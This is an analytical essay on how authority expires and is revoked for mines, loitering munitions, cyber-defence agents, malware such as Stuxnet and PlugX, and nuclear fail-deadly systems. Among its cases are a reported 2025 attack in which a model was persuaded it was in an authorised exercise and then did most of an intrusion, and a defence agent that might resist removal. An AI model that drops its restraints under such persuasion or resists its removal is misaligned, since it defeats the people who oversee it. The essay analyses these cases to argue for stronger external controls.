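*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a CCW protocol, regulates land mines but not anti-ship mines. It distinguishes a mechanism that blows the mine up (self-destruction) from one that makes it inoperable (self-neutralisation). It uses "self-deactivating" only for a mine that stops working because an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

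The protocol sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Out of every 1,000 activated mines:

- at most 100 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days;
- at most 1 may still work as a mine after 120 days, once the backup self-deactivation has had time to act.

If 100 of 1,000 mines remain at day 30 and none blows up later, the backup has to disable at least 99. A 10% failure rate for self-destruction and a 1% failure rate for the backup give a combined rate of 0.1%. An army that scattered 50,000 such mines could leave 5,000 on the ground after a month, and 50 that still worked after four months, without breaking either limit.

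Self-deactivation is a useful backup to self-destruction because it can fail for different reasons. A battery that dies early may prevent a mine from blowing itself up, but it also leaves the fuse without power. Someone still has to remove the explosive.

Other mines have looser rules. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", with no maximum failure rate. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines don't need them inside a fenced and marked area that soldiers watch, provided the army clears the area before abandoning it. But the army is excused from guarding and clearing the area if enemy action forces it out and makes this impossible. Mines with no timer can therefore be left unguarded, which is when a timer would be most useful.

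Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets off the explosive when somebody tampers with the mine. The protocol bans such a device on a self-deactivating mine if the device can keep working after the mine itself has stopped. The same principle would suit autonomous weapons well. A sentry gun whose authorisation has expired, for example, should also lose permission to shoot in its own defence. A draft United Nations clause would bring deactivation into the rules for autonomous weapons.

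Self-destruction protects people who come later, but it can injure anyone nearby when the timer runs out. In March 2026, Iranian state media showed what appeared to be American Gator anti-tank mines near Shiraz. CBS News reported that three weapons experts cited by the open-source investigators Bellingcat had identified the mines, and that US Central Command declined to comment. A Human Rights Watch adviser warned CBS that the mines' self-destruct setting was itself a danger. Civilians who find one cannot tell when it will explode, and the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that moving it can also set it off.

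### How often the mechanisms fail

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put the failure rate at 0.01%, which would leave about 12 unexploded. It reported that no live mines remained after tests of almost 67,000 at a proving ground over 14 years. But a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of Kuwait reported finding 1,977, according to a 2002 investigation by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

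The Department of Defense replied that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. The firm had reported finding 746 unexploded artillery-fired RAAM mines, but American forces had fired only 432, so at least one of those figures must be seriously wrong. Excluding every RAAM mine still leaves 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the number the Pentagon's rate implied for the whole war.

The Army's field manual also contradicted the 0.01% figure, putting the share of scattered mines that fail to self-destruct at 2–5%, or between 2,360 and 5,900 of the mines used in the Gulf. A later Army study found failure rates above 7% for RAAM mines with a short timer and above 10% for those with a long one. GAO also noted that, according to field manuals, the mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard ground, so good results at a proving ground may not carry over to a battlefield.

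A mine that fails isn't always dangerous. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but GAO counted only one hazardous dud among them, and 24 had never armed. But former employees of the contractor described what they thought were Gator mines exploding in Kuwait more than a year after the war, with nobody near enough to trigger them. The batteries should have been dead for months by then, and the employees speculated that the desert heat was the cause.

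The evidence makes the Pentagon's 0.01% hard to believe, but it doesn't show whether the mines met the protocol's limit of one working mine in 1,000 after 120 days. To find out, someone would have had to check how many of the mines in Kuwait could still go off when a person or vehicle disturbed them.

Bomb-disposal teams already treat the self-destruct deadlines on mines with caution. According to the manual, mines with a four-hour timer start self-destructing at 3 hours 12 minutes, so all should be gone by the fourth hour. The longest timer on Gator mines is 15 days, but teams wait 22 days, about 50% longer, before approaching them. An army should treat an expired drone in a field with the same caution.

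### Who has to clear the weapons

Hague Convention VIII requires each country to remove its own mines at the end of a war. A country that laid anchored mines off an enemy's coast must tell the enemy where they are, and each side then clears its own waters.

Amended Protocol II makes each side responsible for the mines it used and requires clearance without delay once active hostilities end. Whoever controls the ground must do the clearing, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. A side that laid mines on land it no longer holds must hand over its records and, as far as the new holder allows, help with expertise and equipment. It may temporarily withhold the records if one side's troops are still on the other's territory.

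Because the duty to clear mines falls on whoever controls the ground, it survives even if the army that laid them and its government have disappeared. But the new holders may not know where the mines are. The protocol therefore requires records of where the mines are, when soldiers laid them and, for scattered mines, how long their self-destruct timers run. Armies must keep copies at a level of command high enough to keep them safe, as far as possible, so that the only map of a minefield isn't lost if a unit's headquarters is shelled.

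Protocol V, which the CCW's parties adopted in 2003, extends similar duties to other unexploded or abandoned munitions. *Mine Action and the Implementation of CCW Protocol V* (2008), a guide from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, sets out these duties and notes that the protocol's technical annex is not legally binding. A loitering munition that runs out of fuel and crashes with a live warhead would very probably count as unexploded ordnance. It may be hard to find, since it could have flown a long way after its last report. The launch record would help searchers more if it included the place where the munition was to come down when its authority expired.

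### Authority that needs renewing

A fixed deadline is crude. A mine's timer runs out even if its owner still needs the minefield, and runs on even if the war ends the next day. A commander who expects to keep her link most of the time can instead give a weapon authority for a very short period and keep renewing it:

1. The control station sends a short coded message every ten seconds.
2. The weapon checks the code and a serial number, so that an enemy can't record an old message and send it again.
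3. Each valid message restarts a timer.
4. If too many messages in a row fail to arrive, the software withdraws permission to attack.

If a weapon needs renewed authorization to keep attacking, an enemy who jams the renewal stops the attack, whereas jamming a recall order would let it continue. The commander can also recall the weapon by not sending a renewal, and jamming cannot prevent this.

The difficulty is that messages go missing even when nothing is wrong. Suppose each message has a 30% chance of being lost, independently of the others, and the weapon stops after *k* misses in a row. A false stop requires one message that arrives, followed by *k* that don't. With 360 messages an hour, the expected number of false stops is

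F = 360 × 0.7 × 0.3^k per hour

Stopping after 3 missed messages gives about 7 false stops an hour, which would make the weapon nearly useless. Stopping after 10 gives about 0.0015 an hour, or one every 28 days of continuous flight. But the weapon may then keep its permission for up to 100 seconds after the last message, and a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 2.8 kilometres in that time.

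Sending messages more often makes the weapon stop sooner and reduces false stops. With one message every two seconds and a limit of 10 misses, the weapon stops within 20 seconds and has about 0.007 false stops an hour. But the station transmits five times as often, which makes it easier for the enemy to find.

All of these figures assume that losses are random. A hill or a jammer blocks many messages in a row, so one loss makes the next much more likely. Suppose the overall loss is still 30%, but after each missed message there is a 90% chance of missing the next one too. The results are very different:

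| Misses before stopping | Longest wait after the last message | False stops an hour, random losses | False stops an hour, clustered losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 0.61 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 100 seconds | 0.0015 | 4.2 |

Waiting for 10 misses now barely helps, and false stops are almost 3,000 times as frequent as the simple formula predicts. Deliberate jamming is even worse, because an enemy who blocks every message for 100 seconds is certain to cause a stop. Engineers who measured only the average loss on a quiet test range could therefore choose a limit that fails in wartime. They need to measure how long the gaps last while someone is trying to jam the link.

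An automatic renewal message shows only that the transmitter has power, so it may keep renewing the weapon's authority after everyone at headquarters is dead. Designers could require a person to confirm the mission every half hour or so, much as some trains stop if the driver doesn't respond to a regular prompt. A crew loyal to a dismissed commander could keep confirming the mission, so the order also needs a final deadline that no renewal can extend, or a renewal code that the commander's superiors can withhold.

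The weapon also needs a clock that an enemy can't change. If it takes the time from satellite navigation, someone who fakes the signal might hold back the time and delay the weapon's expiry. A simple quartz clock that starts counting at launch drifts by only a second or two a day, which is accurate enough. Some malware carries a stop date, which also depends on the clock it uses.

### Enforcing permission outside the AI model

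A deadline does little good if the software that initiates an attack can also ignore the deadline. In another 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes moving the decision about permission from the AI model to a separate mechanism, which would check each action when the system tries to carry it out. He would strengthen this mechanism by anchoring it in hardware that the AI doesn't control.

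In a loitering munition, this could be a small circuit between the targeting computer and the warhead's fuse. The circuit would hold the timer and check the renewals. If the renewals stopped, it would cut the connection, even if the targeting software had identified a gun with high confidence.

Oktenli's reason is that people can persuade an AI model to drop its restraints. He cites a cyberattack, disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into the networks of about thirty organisations. Arguments have no effect on a circuit that only checks codes and a clock. *Artificial Id* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that adapt as they work. It recommends limiting their authority by time, type of action and budget, and keeping the power to revoke it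 independent of the agents, so that they can't widen their authority as they adapt.

The separate mechanism would also make the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation didn't arrive within a set time. Today a person "on the loop" may find that the machine has acted before she could object. Under Oktenli's rule, the machine wouldn't act if she stayed silent, died or lost her link to it.

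He would vary the rule with the stakes. A system might collect more sensor data or move on its own, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. The operator would see only a few possible outcomes: the system acts, hands the decision to a human, holds or aborts.

Oktenli also worries about harmless-looking steps that add up to serious harm, but his proposal is less convincing on this problem. Checking each action against the importance of its target won't necessarily reveal where a series of small actions is leading. The problem is manageable with a weapon, because the series normally ends in a strike that the circuit can block, but it is harder when no single step causes the harm.

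The essay is a proposal with no test results. It argues that an outside mechanism could control a system whose inner workings can't be inspected, which would suit armies that buy AI from companies. But the mechanism would still depend on that system for some of its information. For example, a circuit could verify that an attack on artillery was approved, but it would rely on the system to identify whether the object in the camera picture is a gun or a tractor.

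### Rejecting out-of-date approvals

An approval can also go out of date before a system uses it. An operator might approve an attack at noon, and her commander might forbid attacks in that area at 12:01, but the munition might still have the approval in its memory when it reaches its target at 12:02.

Mehdi Shajari, an independent researcher, deals with this problem in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. His system gives the agent's current authority a version number, which he calls an epoch, and raises it by one whenever that authority changes. Every approval carries the number that was current when the system issued it, and a gateway refuses any approval whose number is no longer current. In the example above, the noon approval might carry number 41. The commander's ban would raise the current number to 42, so the munition would need a new approval.

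Shajari tested the idea on a software agent that traded shares through a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the system cut the agent's limit from $10,000 to $1,000 an order, ended its permission to trade with real money, and raised the version number from 1 to 2. In a separate test, the agent presented an approval from version 1 after the change to version 2. The gateway refused it, and no order reached the broker. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme did not raise the version number, so earlier approvals stayed valid.

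These tests show that the mechanism works on one computer in the situations Shajari designed for it. He is candid about how much they leave out:

- The broker was part of the prototype, so the tests didn't show whether an outside system would respect the version numbers.
- No network stood between the gateway and the source of authority.
- Nobody tried to forge, delay or suppress the evidence on which the system relied.
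- All the results come from trading, and he didn't compare his system with good existing alternatives.

The missing network is the biggest gap for a weapon that has lost contact. If the commander's ban can't reach the munition, its gateway will still hold the number 41 and accept the noon approval. Shajari's design addresses this with a freshness limit, under which a gateway that hasn't confirmed the current number recently enough must refuse the action or request a complete new authorisation. A jammed munition can't request one, so it has to refuse. When a weapon is out of contact, continuous authorisation therefore works only as well as its expiry time, which the experiments didn't test.

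The design also can't respond to an event that no person or sensor reports. If a commander's death goes unreported, for example, the version number stays the same. The design also can't undo an action that has passed the point of no return. Shajari's example is a payment that a bank has already accepted. For a missile that nobody can steer or call off after launch, that point is the launch. The gateway should therefore check the version number when the weapon selects a target and again at the last moment when it can still break off.

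### Jamming as an off switch, and other objections

Military critics have good reason to worry about a weapon that stops operating when it no longer receives messages. A jammer may cost far less than the munitions it disables, and an enemy can reuse it the next day. Shajari sees a similar danger in his own system, an "authority-denial attack" in which an adversary keeps producing alarming evidence so that the system keeps reducing its own authority. He suggests asking for corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous and withdrawing only the permissions it affects, but he hasn't tested either remedy against an attacker.

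The simplest remedy for a weapon is to allow a longer silence before its permission expires. If a munition keeps its permission for 20 minutes after the last valid message, an enemy has to block every message for 20 minutes, probably over a large area, to make it expire. At the illustrative rate used earlier, where facts go out of date at 0.05 an hour, the chance that everything behind the order still holds after 20 minutes is about 98%. That is a reasonable risk over an empty battlefield but a poor one just before a ceasefire. A commander who knows that talks will finish at midnight can also set midnight as a final deadline.

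Letting the weapon go longer without a renewal doesn't help where jamming lasts for the whole flight, as it may in Ukraine. If the weapon could fly the whole way without one, renewals would be pointless and only the fixed deadline would restrain it. An army then has to choose between a weapon that the enemy can switch off by jamming and one that nobody can switch off before the deadline. That choice should depend on how wide an area the weapon covers, how long it flies and who lives there. Near villages, the army should usually choose the weapon that the enemy can switch off.

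The objection is weakest for the weapons that would be most dangerous to stop, such as a ship's missile defence. The crew who supervise it are on board, so renewals can travel by cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. If the renewals stop, the likely cause is damage or casualties on the ship. The survivors may then need the system more than ever, so its permission to shoot down incoming missiles should last longer, but any permission to fire on ships or aircraft that aren't attacking should not be extended.

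An enemy who can already stop a weapon by jamming gains little by forging an order to stop for a few minutes. A forged order to shut down permanently is much more valuable, since one short message might leave a whole fleet of drones disabled after the jamming ends. The checks on an order should therefore be light for a temporary stop, strict for a permanent one, and strictest for a renewal, because a forged renewal could keep a weapon attacking against its owner's wishes. This would also have helped with Onoda's problem, since a soldier who doubts a surrender order can at least stop shooting while he checks it.

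GAO reported that after the Gulf War, US Army officials wanted conventional mines that soldiers could turn on, turn off or destroy by remote control. Being able to turn the mines off would have made a minefield safer for American troops to cross. The code for turning them on would have needed much better protection than the code for turning them off, because an enemy who learned it could wait until the troops were in the middle of the minefield and then activate the mines.

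In most cases, a drone can still fly home after its authority to attack expires, so the army doesn't lose an expensive weapon halfway through a mission. A munition that can't land will be lost, and it has to come down somewhere with its warhead. Blowing it up in the air may drop burning fragments on a village, while letting it come down intact may give the enemy a working weapon. Planners can reduce both risks by choosing an empty place for it to crash and having the fuse disable itself on the way there. They also have to set the expiry early enough to leave fuel for that flight.

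## Cyber defence agents and software that outlives its operators

A loitering munition that nobody can recall will eventually run out of fuel. Software has no such limit, because it uses the power, memory and network connection of whatever computer it is on. An army can fence off a minefield, but a program may be on thousands of computers that belong to strangers. Even after an owner removes the program from a computer, restoring an old backup may bring it back.

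Expiry is also harder to enforce when software copies itself. Suppose a program deletes itself 30 days after it reaches a computer, but makes one copy of itself on day 10 and another on day 20. If each copy starts a new 30-day timer and copies itself on the same schedule, 110 copies will be running after 90 days, even though each one deletes itself on time. If the copies keep the original deadline instead, they all stop on day 30.

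### NATO's design for a defence agent

A NATO research group called IST-152 has designed a program to fight malware, meaning hostile software, on military networks. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, assume that an enemy has already got malware into a computer on a vehicle, ship or drone. Jamming or radio silence may prevent specialists elsewhere from helping, and the crew, if there is one, probably lacks the skill or the time. An agent on the vehicle's own computers therefore has to do most of the work alone. It has five main functions:

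1. **Sensing.** The agent collects data about the computers and about itself, and compares them with known patterns to identify a problem.
2. **Planning and action selection.** It works out possible responses, ranks them by factors such as cost, speed and risk, and chooses one that fits its goals.
3. **Action execution.** It carries out the plan, checks whether each step worked and what else changed, and adjusts the plan if necessary.
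4. **Collaboration.** When it can communicate, it shares information with other agents, a control centre or a person, and may negotiate a joint response.
5. **Learning.** It uses the results to improve the other functions.

In a hypothetical example, a maintenance computer passes malware to a parked vehicle. An agent detects the malware probing the vehicle's network and alerts the agents on other systems. When the malware changes a file in the system that tracks friendly and enemy forces, a second agent starts a diagnostic check. A third blocks any change to the radio's settings. The agents then isolate their systems, and the maintenance team finds the malware. On a moving vehicle, the agents might have to keep a mission going with some systems out of action.

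Kott and colleagues describe two ways to organise the agents. A master agent can direct the others, which is simple but makes the defence depend on one program. Agents that coordinate as equals can keep protecting parts of the vehicle even when they lose contact with each other, but switching off the whole defence then means reaching each agent separately.

### Authority to delete, isolate or counterattack

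Under the NATO design, an agent may delete or quarantine software only within its rules of engagement, and only on the computer where it is installed. It may copy itself only in exceptional, well-specified conditions, and only to another friendly computer. People must be able to observe, direct and change what it does whenever communications allow.

These limits make the agent much easier to authorise than a weapon, because a commander can accept damage to her own network on behalf of the force that owns it. Kott and colleagues still concede that the agent may "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data, and they weigh this against the deaths that enemy malware could cause. A later overview, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023), makes the same comparison. How much harm the agent could do depends on what the computer is used for. Quarantining a program is a nuisance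 on a computer that tracks spare parts, but it could kill the crew on one that aims a ship's missile defence. A commander therefore needs to set the agent's authority separately for each machine.

The last column of this table applies the rule that a system out of contact may give up functions but should not add any.

| Action | Whose computer it affects | Authority the agent needs | Reasonable limit after losing contact |
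|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and record | Its own side's | Standing permission from the network's commander | Continue |
| Isolate a program or computer | Its own side's | Advance authorisation that lists the systems it must never cut off | Continue, if someone can reverse it later |
| Delete software or data | Its own side's | Rules of engagement with limits for each machine | Delete only if leaving the malware alone would be more dangerous |
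| Copy itself | Its own side's | Specific permission, with a deadline that every copy inherits | Make no copies unless the order provides for them |
| Counterattack | The enemy's, or a bystander's | A government decision with a basis in international law | Never |

Counterattacks need the most authority because an attack often arrives through a computer whose owner knows nothing about it. An agent that struck back at that computer might disable a hospital's system. The NATO rule that confines deletion to the agent's own computer prevents this.

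The design gives less detail on how the agent's work should end. Its key requirements include hiding from enemy malware and resisting compromise, but they don't set an expiry date or specify who may remove the agent if its controller never returns. If the government that installed the agent falls, the new administrators may not know it is there. If they find it and try to delete it, it may treat them as intruders and resist.

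After its expiry date, the agent could continue only to watch and record, so that the network would keep some protection. Any order to stop the agent needs strict checks, not the light ones that suit a temporary stop order for a munition, because an enemy would want to forge such an order before attacking the network. More than one office should hold the codes. Armies should also keep a list of where they have installed agents, for the same reason that they map their minefields.

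Kott and colleagues knew of no agent with all these capabilities when they wrote. No armed force appears to have published a field test of one in 2025 or 2026. The recent evidence is mostly about attackers. Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute describes a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), seven months after the AI-run intrusion disclosed in November 2025. An AI model had linked vulnerabilities across simulated company networks in a controlled evaluation, and the agencies expected such models to reshape cyber operations fundamentally within months. Faster attacks strengthen the argument for defences that don't wait for a person, but they are little evidence of whether an agent can judge correctly what to delete.

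### Stuxnet's stop date

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A US government programme reportedly created it. Its target computers were probably not connected to the internet, so its makers couldn't rely on sending it instructions after release. The security company Symantec found that they had therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. They had to make all their decisions before releasing it.

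Stuxnet's developers limited it in much the same ways that armies limit a loitering munition. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an early version that checked the labels and layout of a plant's equipment against those at Natanz before attacking. In later versions, a copy on a USB stick deleted itself from the stick after infecting three computers. These versions also had a stop date of 24 June 2012, after which the program would not install itself on a new computer.

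Stuxnet still spread widely. By 29 September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and Symantec had recorded infections in more than 155 countries. The target check could keep the sabotage code from acting in the wrong factory, but it did not stop the worm from infecting other computers.

Stuxnet's stop date limited only how long the worm could spread, although a deadline on attacking would matter more for a weapon. Liam O Murchu of Symantec explained in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) that after the date the code would still run on an infected computer but would no longer copy itself to USB sticks. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, told TechNewsWorld that the worm was "more like neutered, rather than dead", because it could go on damaging centrifuges in a plant it had already infected.

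Stuxnet's ways of spreading did not all have the same deadline. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, from the security company Kaspersky, found that one of the worm's other ways of spreading stopped working on 1 June 2011, while another checked only that the date was before January 2030. The worm also took the date from the infected computer, so a computer whose clock was years behind could have kept spreading it. On a factory computer with no internet connection, such an error might go unnoticed.

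The makers of the early version programmed it to stop contacting their servers, their main line of communication with it, on 11 January 2009 but to keep spreading until 4 July. For those 174 days, it would go on infecting computers without checking the servers for new instructions. Infected computers could still pass updates to each other, but somebody would first have had to introduce an updated copy. McDonald and colleagues note the gap without explaining it.

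Stop dates are rare in malware, and O Murchu called one in a finished program "very unusual". Securelist guesses that Stuxnet's makers expected to have replaced or retired it by June 2012. SecurityWeek compares Stuxnet with two other programs that targeted Iran. Duqu expired after 30 days, and the people controlling Flame sent it a removal command soon after it was discovered.

### The PlugX takeover

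PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. Hackers linked to China have used it since at least 2008. In 2020, the group Mustang Panda added the ability to spread through USB sticks, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. Infected computers contacted a fixed internet address for instructions. The operators later gave up the address, but the program kept spreading.

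In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that soon after the company connected a server to it, infected computers were sending about a thousand requests a second. Between 90,000 and 100,000 different internet addresses contacted the server each day, and over six months the total passed 2.5 million, from over 170 countries.

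The larger figure is an unreliable count of infected computers because internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so the same computer can be counted more than once. Sekoia nevertheless told The Hacker News (2024) that the worm had affected several million victims. The daily figure is more reliable, but it can be too low because a whole office may share one address.

Sekoia could now send commands to the infected computers, like the technician who can still log in to a fallen government's sentry guns. SecurityWeek reported that anyone else who took over the server or intercepted its traffic could do the same. The computers formed a botnet, a group of infected machines that someone can control together, and Aimé and Meslay warned that "a dead botnet might not be truly dead". A criminal who bought the address first could have put the whole group to new uses.

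The researchers found two ways to remove the worm. The simpler was to send the self-delete command that its makers had built in. This cleaned the computer but not an infected USB stick, which could then infect the computer again. The other was to send their own program, which also cleaned any stick plugged into the computer. The researchers called this "very intrusive" because it moved and deleted files on somebody else's property. Neither method could reach a computer that never went online or a stick that was not plugged in.

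Sekoia left the decision to each country's authorities, who would list the networks they wanted to clean and get access to the system for three months. French judicial authorities began their operation on 18 July 2024 with help from Europol, the EU's police agency.

Thirty-four countries asked for data about infections on their networks and 22 were interested in removing the PlugX worm, but only ten did so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The operation sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 internet addresses. In the United States, the FBI removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The ten countries may include the United States, but even if they don't, the two totals add up to fewer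 than 10,000, compared with at least 90,000 addresses that had been making contact every day. Sekoia explained that the countries asking for removal were not the most heavily infected.

### Who may shut down software whose owner is gone?

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, a sworn statement requesting the ninth and last PlugX warrant, sets out the FBI's legal argument. A US federal rule allows one judge to authorise remote searches of computers in many places if hackers have damaged machines in at least five court districts. Each warrant covered 14 days, and the FBI renewed them repeatedly from August 2024 until January 2025.

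The French-held server requested each infected computer's internet address and sent the self-delete command only to those in the United States. The FBI had first tested the command to make sure it did not affect legitimate files. The warrant did not allow agents to read or copy the contents of people's files. The owners heard about the operation only afterwards, through their internet providers, because the FBI feared that early publicity would prompt the hackers to change the malware.

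The affidavit describes Mustang Panda as the current user of the PlugX worm, even though the French police held the server by then. Whether the hackers could still control the infected computers made little difference to the legal argument, because they had broken the law by infecting them. A court can therefore order the removal of malware without deciding whether its owner has abandoned it.

The argument would not work for software that somebody installed lawfully and then left behind. Suppose NATO put defence agents on a partner country's network and the partner's government later collapsed. Nobody would have hacked the network, so there would be no crime to justify a warrant like the FBI's. Whoever lawfully ran the computers after the collapse would be the best candidate to remove the agents, perhaps with NATO's help. An agreement made before installation could give them that role and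 require NATO to hand over the removal codes.

A warrant from a court in Philadelphia also gives no authority over a computer in Lagos. Aimé and Meslay proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each state decides whether to remove the worm from computers on its own networks. This is the most defensible arrangement available, but it leaves the worm in place wherever a government doesn't respond. It can also be hard to tell which country a computer is in, because one using a satellite provider or a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another computer, may appear to be somewhere else. Sekoia therefore asked governments to specify networks instead of relying on where computers appeared to be.

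Clean-ups are harder if the operators are still active. During a different operation against a botnet run by Chinese state hackers, someone tried and failed to block the FBI by flooding its servers with traffic, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A device's manufacturer may also have stopped supporting it. In another case, the department obtained court approval to delete malware from internet routers whose manufacturers no longer issued security updates. Somebody would still have to replace the routers, because deleting the malware didn't bring the updates back.

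### The law on autonomous cyber capabilities

Liivoja and Väljataga edited *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021) for the CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. In their introduction, they complain that lawyers have discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons on "parallel tracks". The Geneva experts avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, and the drafters of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy set cyber aside because they were short of time and feared complicating the subject further. The editors find this odd, since programmers always write software's instructions ahead of time. They suggest that Stuxnet was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on whether software counts as a weapon. The contributors give their own opinions, which are not necessarily NATO's.

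Its chapters cover subjects including sovereignty, attribution, precautions in attack and command responsibility. Stuxnet and PlugX show why these questions are difficult for software that nobody is directing.

**Sovereignty** is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Governments disagree about whether entering a computer abroad without damaging it breaks international law. Britain has argued that there is no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while France takes a much stricter view. On a strict view, even a helpful deletion command could be unlawful without the country's consent. The PlugX operation avoided this problem by asking countries for permission first. The strict view also means that a state can't justify letting a self-copying program spread across borders merely by showing that it does no damage on most of the computers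 it reaches.

**Attribution** means deciding whether an act legally counts as a state's own. Copying shouldn't change the answer, because every copy of a worm results from the decision to release the first. Attribution is harder when someone else takes control of the worm. The US Justice Department says the Chinese government paid Mustang Panda to develop this version of PlugX. If a criminal had bought the address for $7 and used it to wipe people's files, the attack would have been his choice, but possible only because of the earlier infections. It would make sense to hold him responsible for the new commands and the original operators responsible for leaving so many computers open to takeover.

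The **duty to keep control** comes mainly from the rules on precautions in attack. These include cancelling an attack, which a worm's makers can't do once it stops contacting them. They therefore have to meet as much of the duty as they can before releasing it, by having it check for a narrowly defined target and setting one date after which every copy stops both spreading and attacking. Stuxnet checked for its target but had no deadline covering both. If these precautions aren't enough for a particular operation, the makers shouldn't release the worm.

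Oktenli also sees a problem with speed. He argues in a 2026 essay that when a machine completes an action before its supervisor can intervene, the action was "in practice, taken without authority". This claim is too broad. If a commander authorises a defence agent in advance to delete malware and it does exactly that, it acts on her authority whether or not she is watching. The claim does fit an agent that deletes something her order never covered while she is still reading the alert.

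Oktenli also points to the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to develop standard methods for assessing AI models and to set up senior oversight of advanced systems. Officials could use those assessments to check whether a cyber defence agent has a deadline and whether someone other than its original controller can remove it.

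## Nuclear systems designed to outlast their commanders

Designers of most weapons and software try to limit what happens after command ends, but some nuclear arrangements exist for that situation. A government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders and escape retaliation may arrange for its missiles to fire even if those leaders are dead. Such an arrangement is called fail-deadly. Silence from headquarters is one of its conditions for attacking, whereas a loitering munition with renewable authority loses its permission to attack when messages from headquarters stop.

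The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Russia is believed to have kept. Britain and the United States have prepared for the loss of their commanders by giving people orders in advance.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

Few official papers on Perimeter are public, so most accounts rest on interviews and memoirs. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and with American officials who confirmed key details. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, is more cautious. Their accounts agree on most of the sequence:

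1. **Activation.** In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff received a credible warning of attack, it would set up a conference call with the political and military leaders, who could then send a "preliminary command". This opened the channels for a launch order and gave at least one reserve command post authority to issue one under certain conditions. Blair reports that the message included part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
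2. **Nuclear explosions.** The reserve post had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Blair describes electronic devices that detected explosions nearby.
3. **Loss of the leadership.** The post also had to establish that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone. In Blair's account, the equipment registered a break in communications.
4. **The launch order.** If all these conditions held, the post could order a launch. Blair and Podvig disagree about how much of this step was automatic.
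5. **Command rockets.** The order went to special rockets that carried radio transmitters. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would signal directly to missiles in their silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. Blair adds that missiles on trucks would also have fired without their crews.

The evidence is best for the last step, because the Soviet Union tested it. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

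### Did anyone have to decide?

Blair writes that only a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was fully automated. Podvig denies that the system ever operated automatically. He says someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide, but that no outsider knows how much freedom the crew had.

A Soviet document supports Podvig. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the complaint. Belyakov wrote it the year after the Kapustin Yar test, and he is unlikely to have asked for a system that the industry he oversaw had just demonstrated.

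However, the document doesn't show how much the crew could decide, which depended on orders and training that remain secret. If they had to turn a key whenever three lights came on, they decided nothing, but if they could refuse because the lights made no sense, Perimeter was closer to a reserve headquarters with an unusual way of sending orders.

It is also unclear how Perimeter works today. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that it is functioning and has been improved, but Podvig warns that current procedures may differ from the Soviet ones.

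The Soviet leaders could prevent a Perimeter launch by staying alive and in contact, since the third condition would not be met. But neither Blair nor Podvig describes a step for withdrawing the preliminary command. If a crisis ended but nobody reset the system, the reserve post might keep its conditional authority. Once the command rockets were in the air, there would be very little time to intervene, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

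### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on four submarines, one of which is always on patrol. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw policy on nuclear command, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that only the prime minister can order a launch. In a crisis, the prime minister may name deputies who can make that decision if the prime minister dies. Gower stresses that the armed forces have no formal say in whether to launch.

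In case an attack kills all of these people, each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanding officer of each submarine, to be kept sealed on board. James Acton's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007) lists four possible orders that a "veteran nuclear planner" described to the historian Peter Hennessy: accept American command, sail to Australia, retaliate, or use your own judgement. Other accounts replace the American and Australian options with a general order to join a surviving ally, and add an order not to retaliate.

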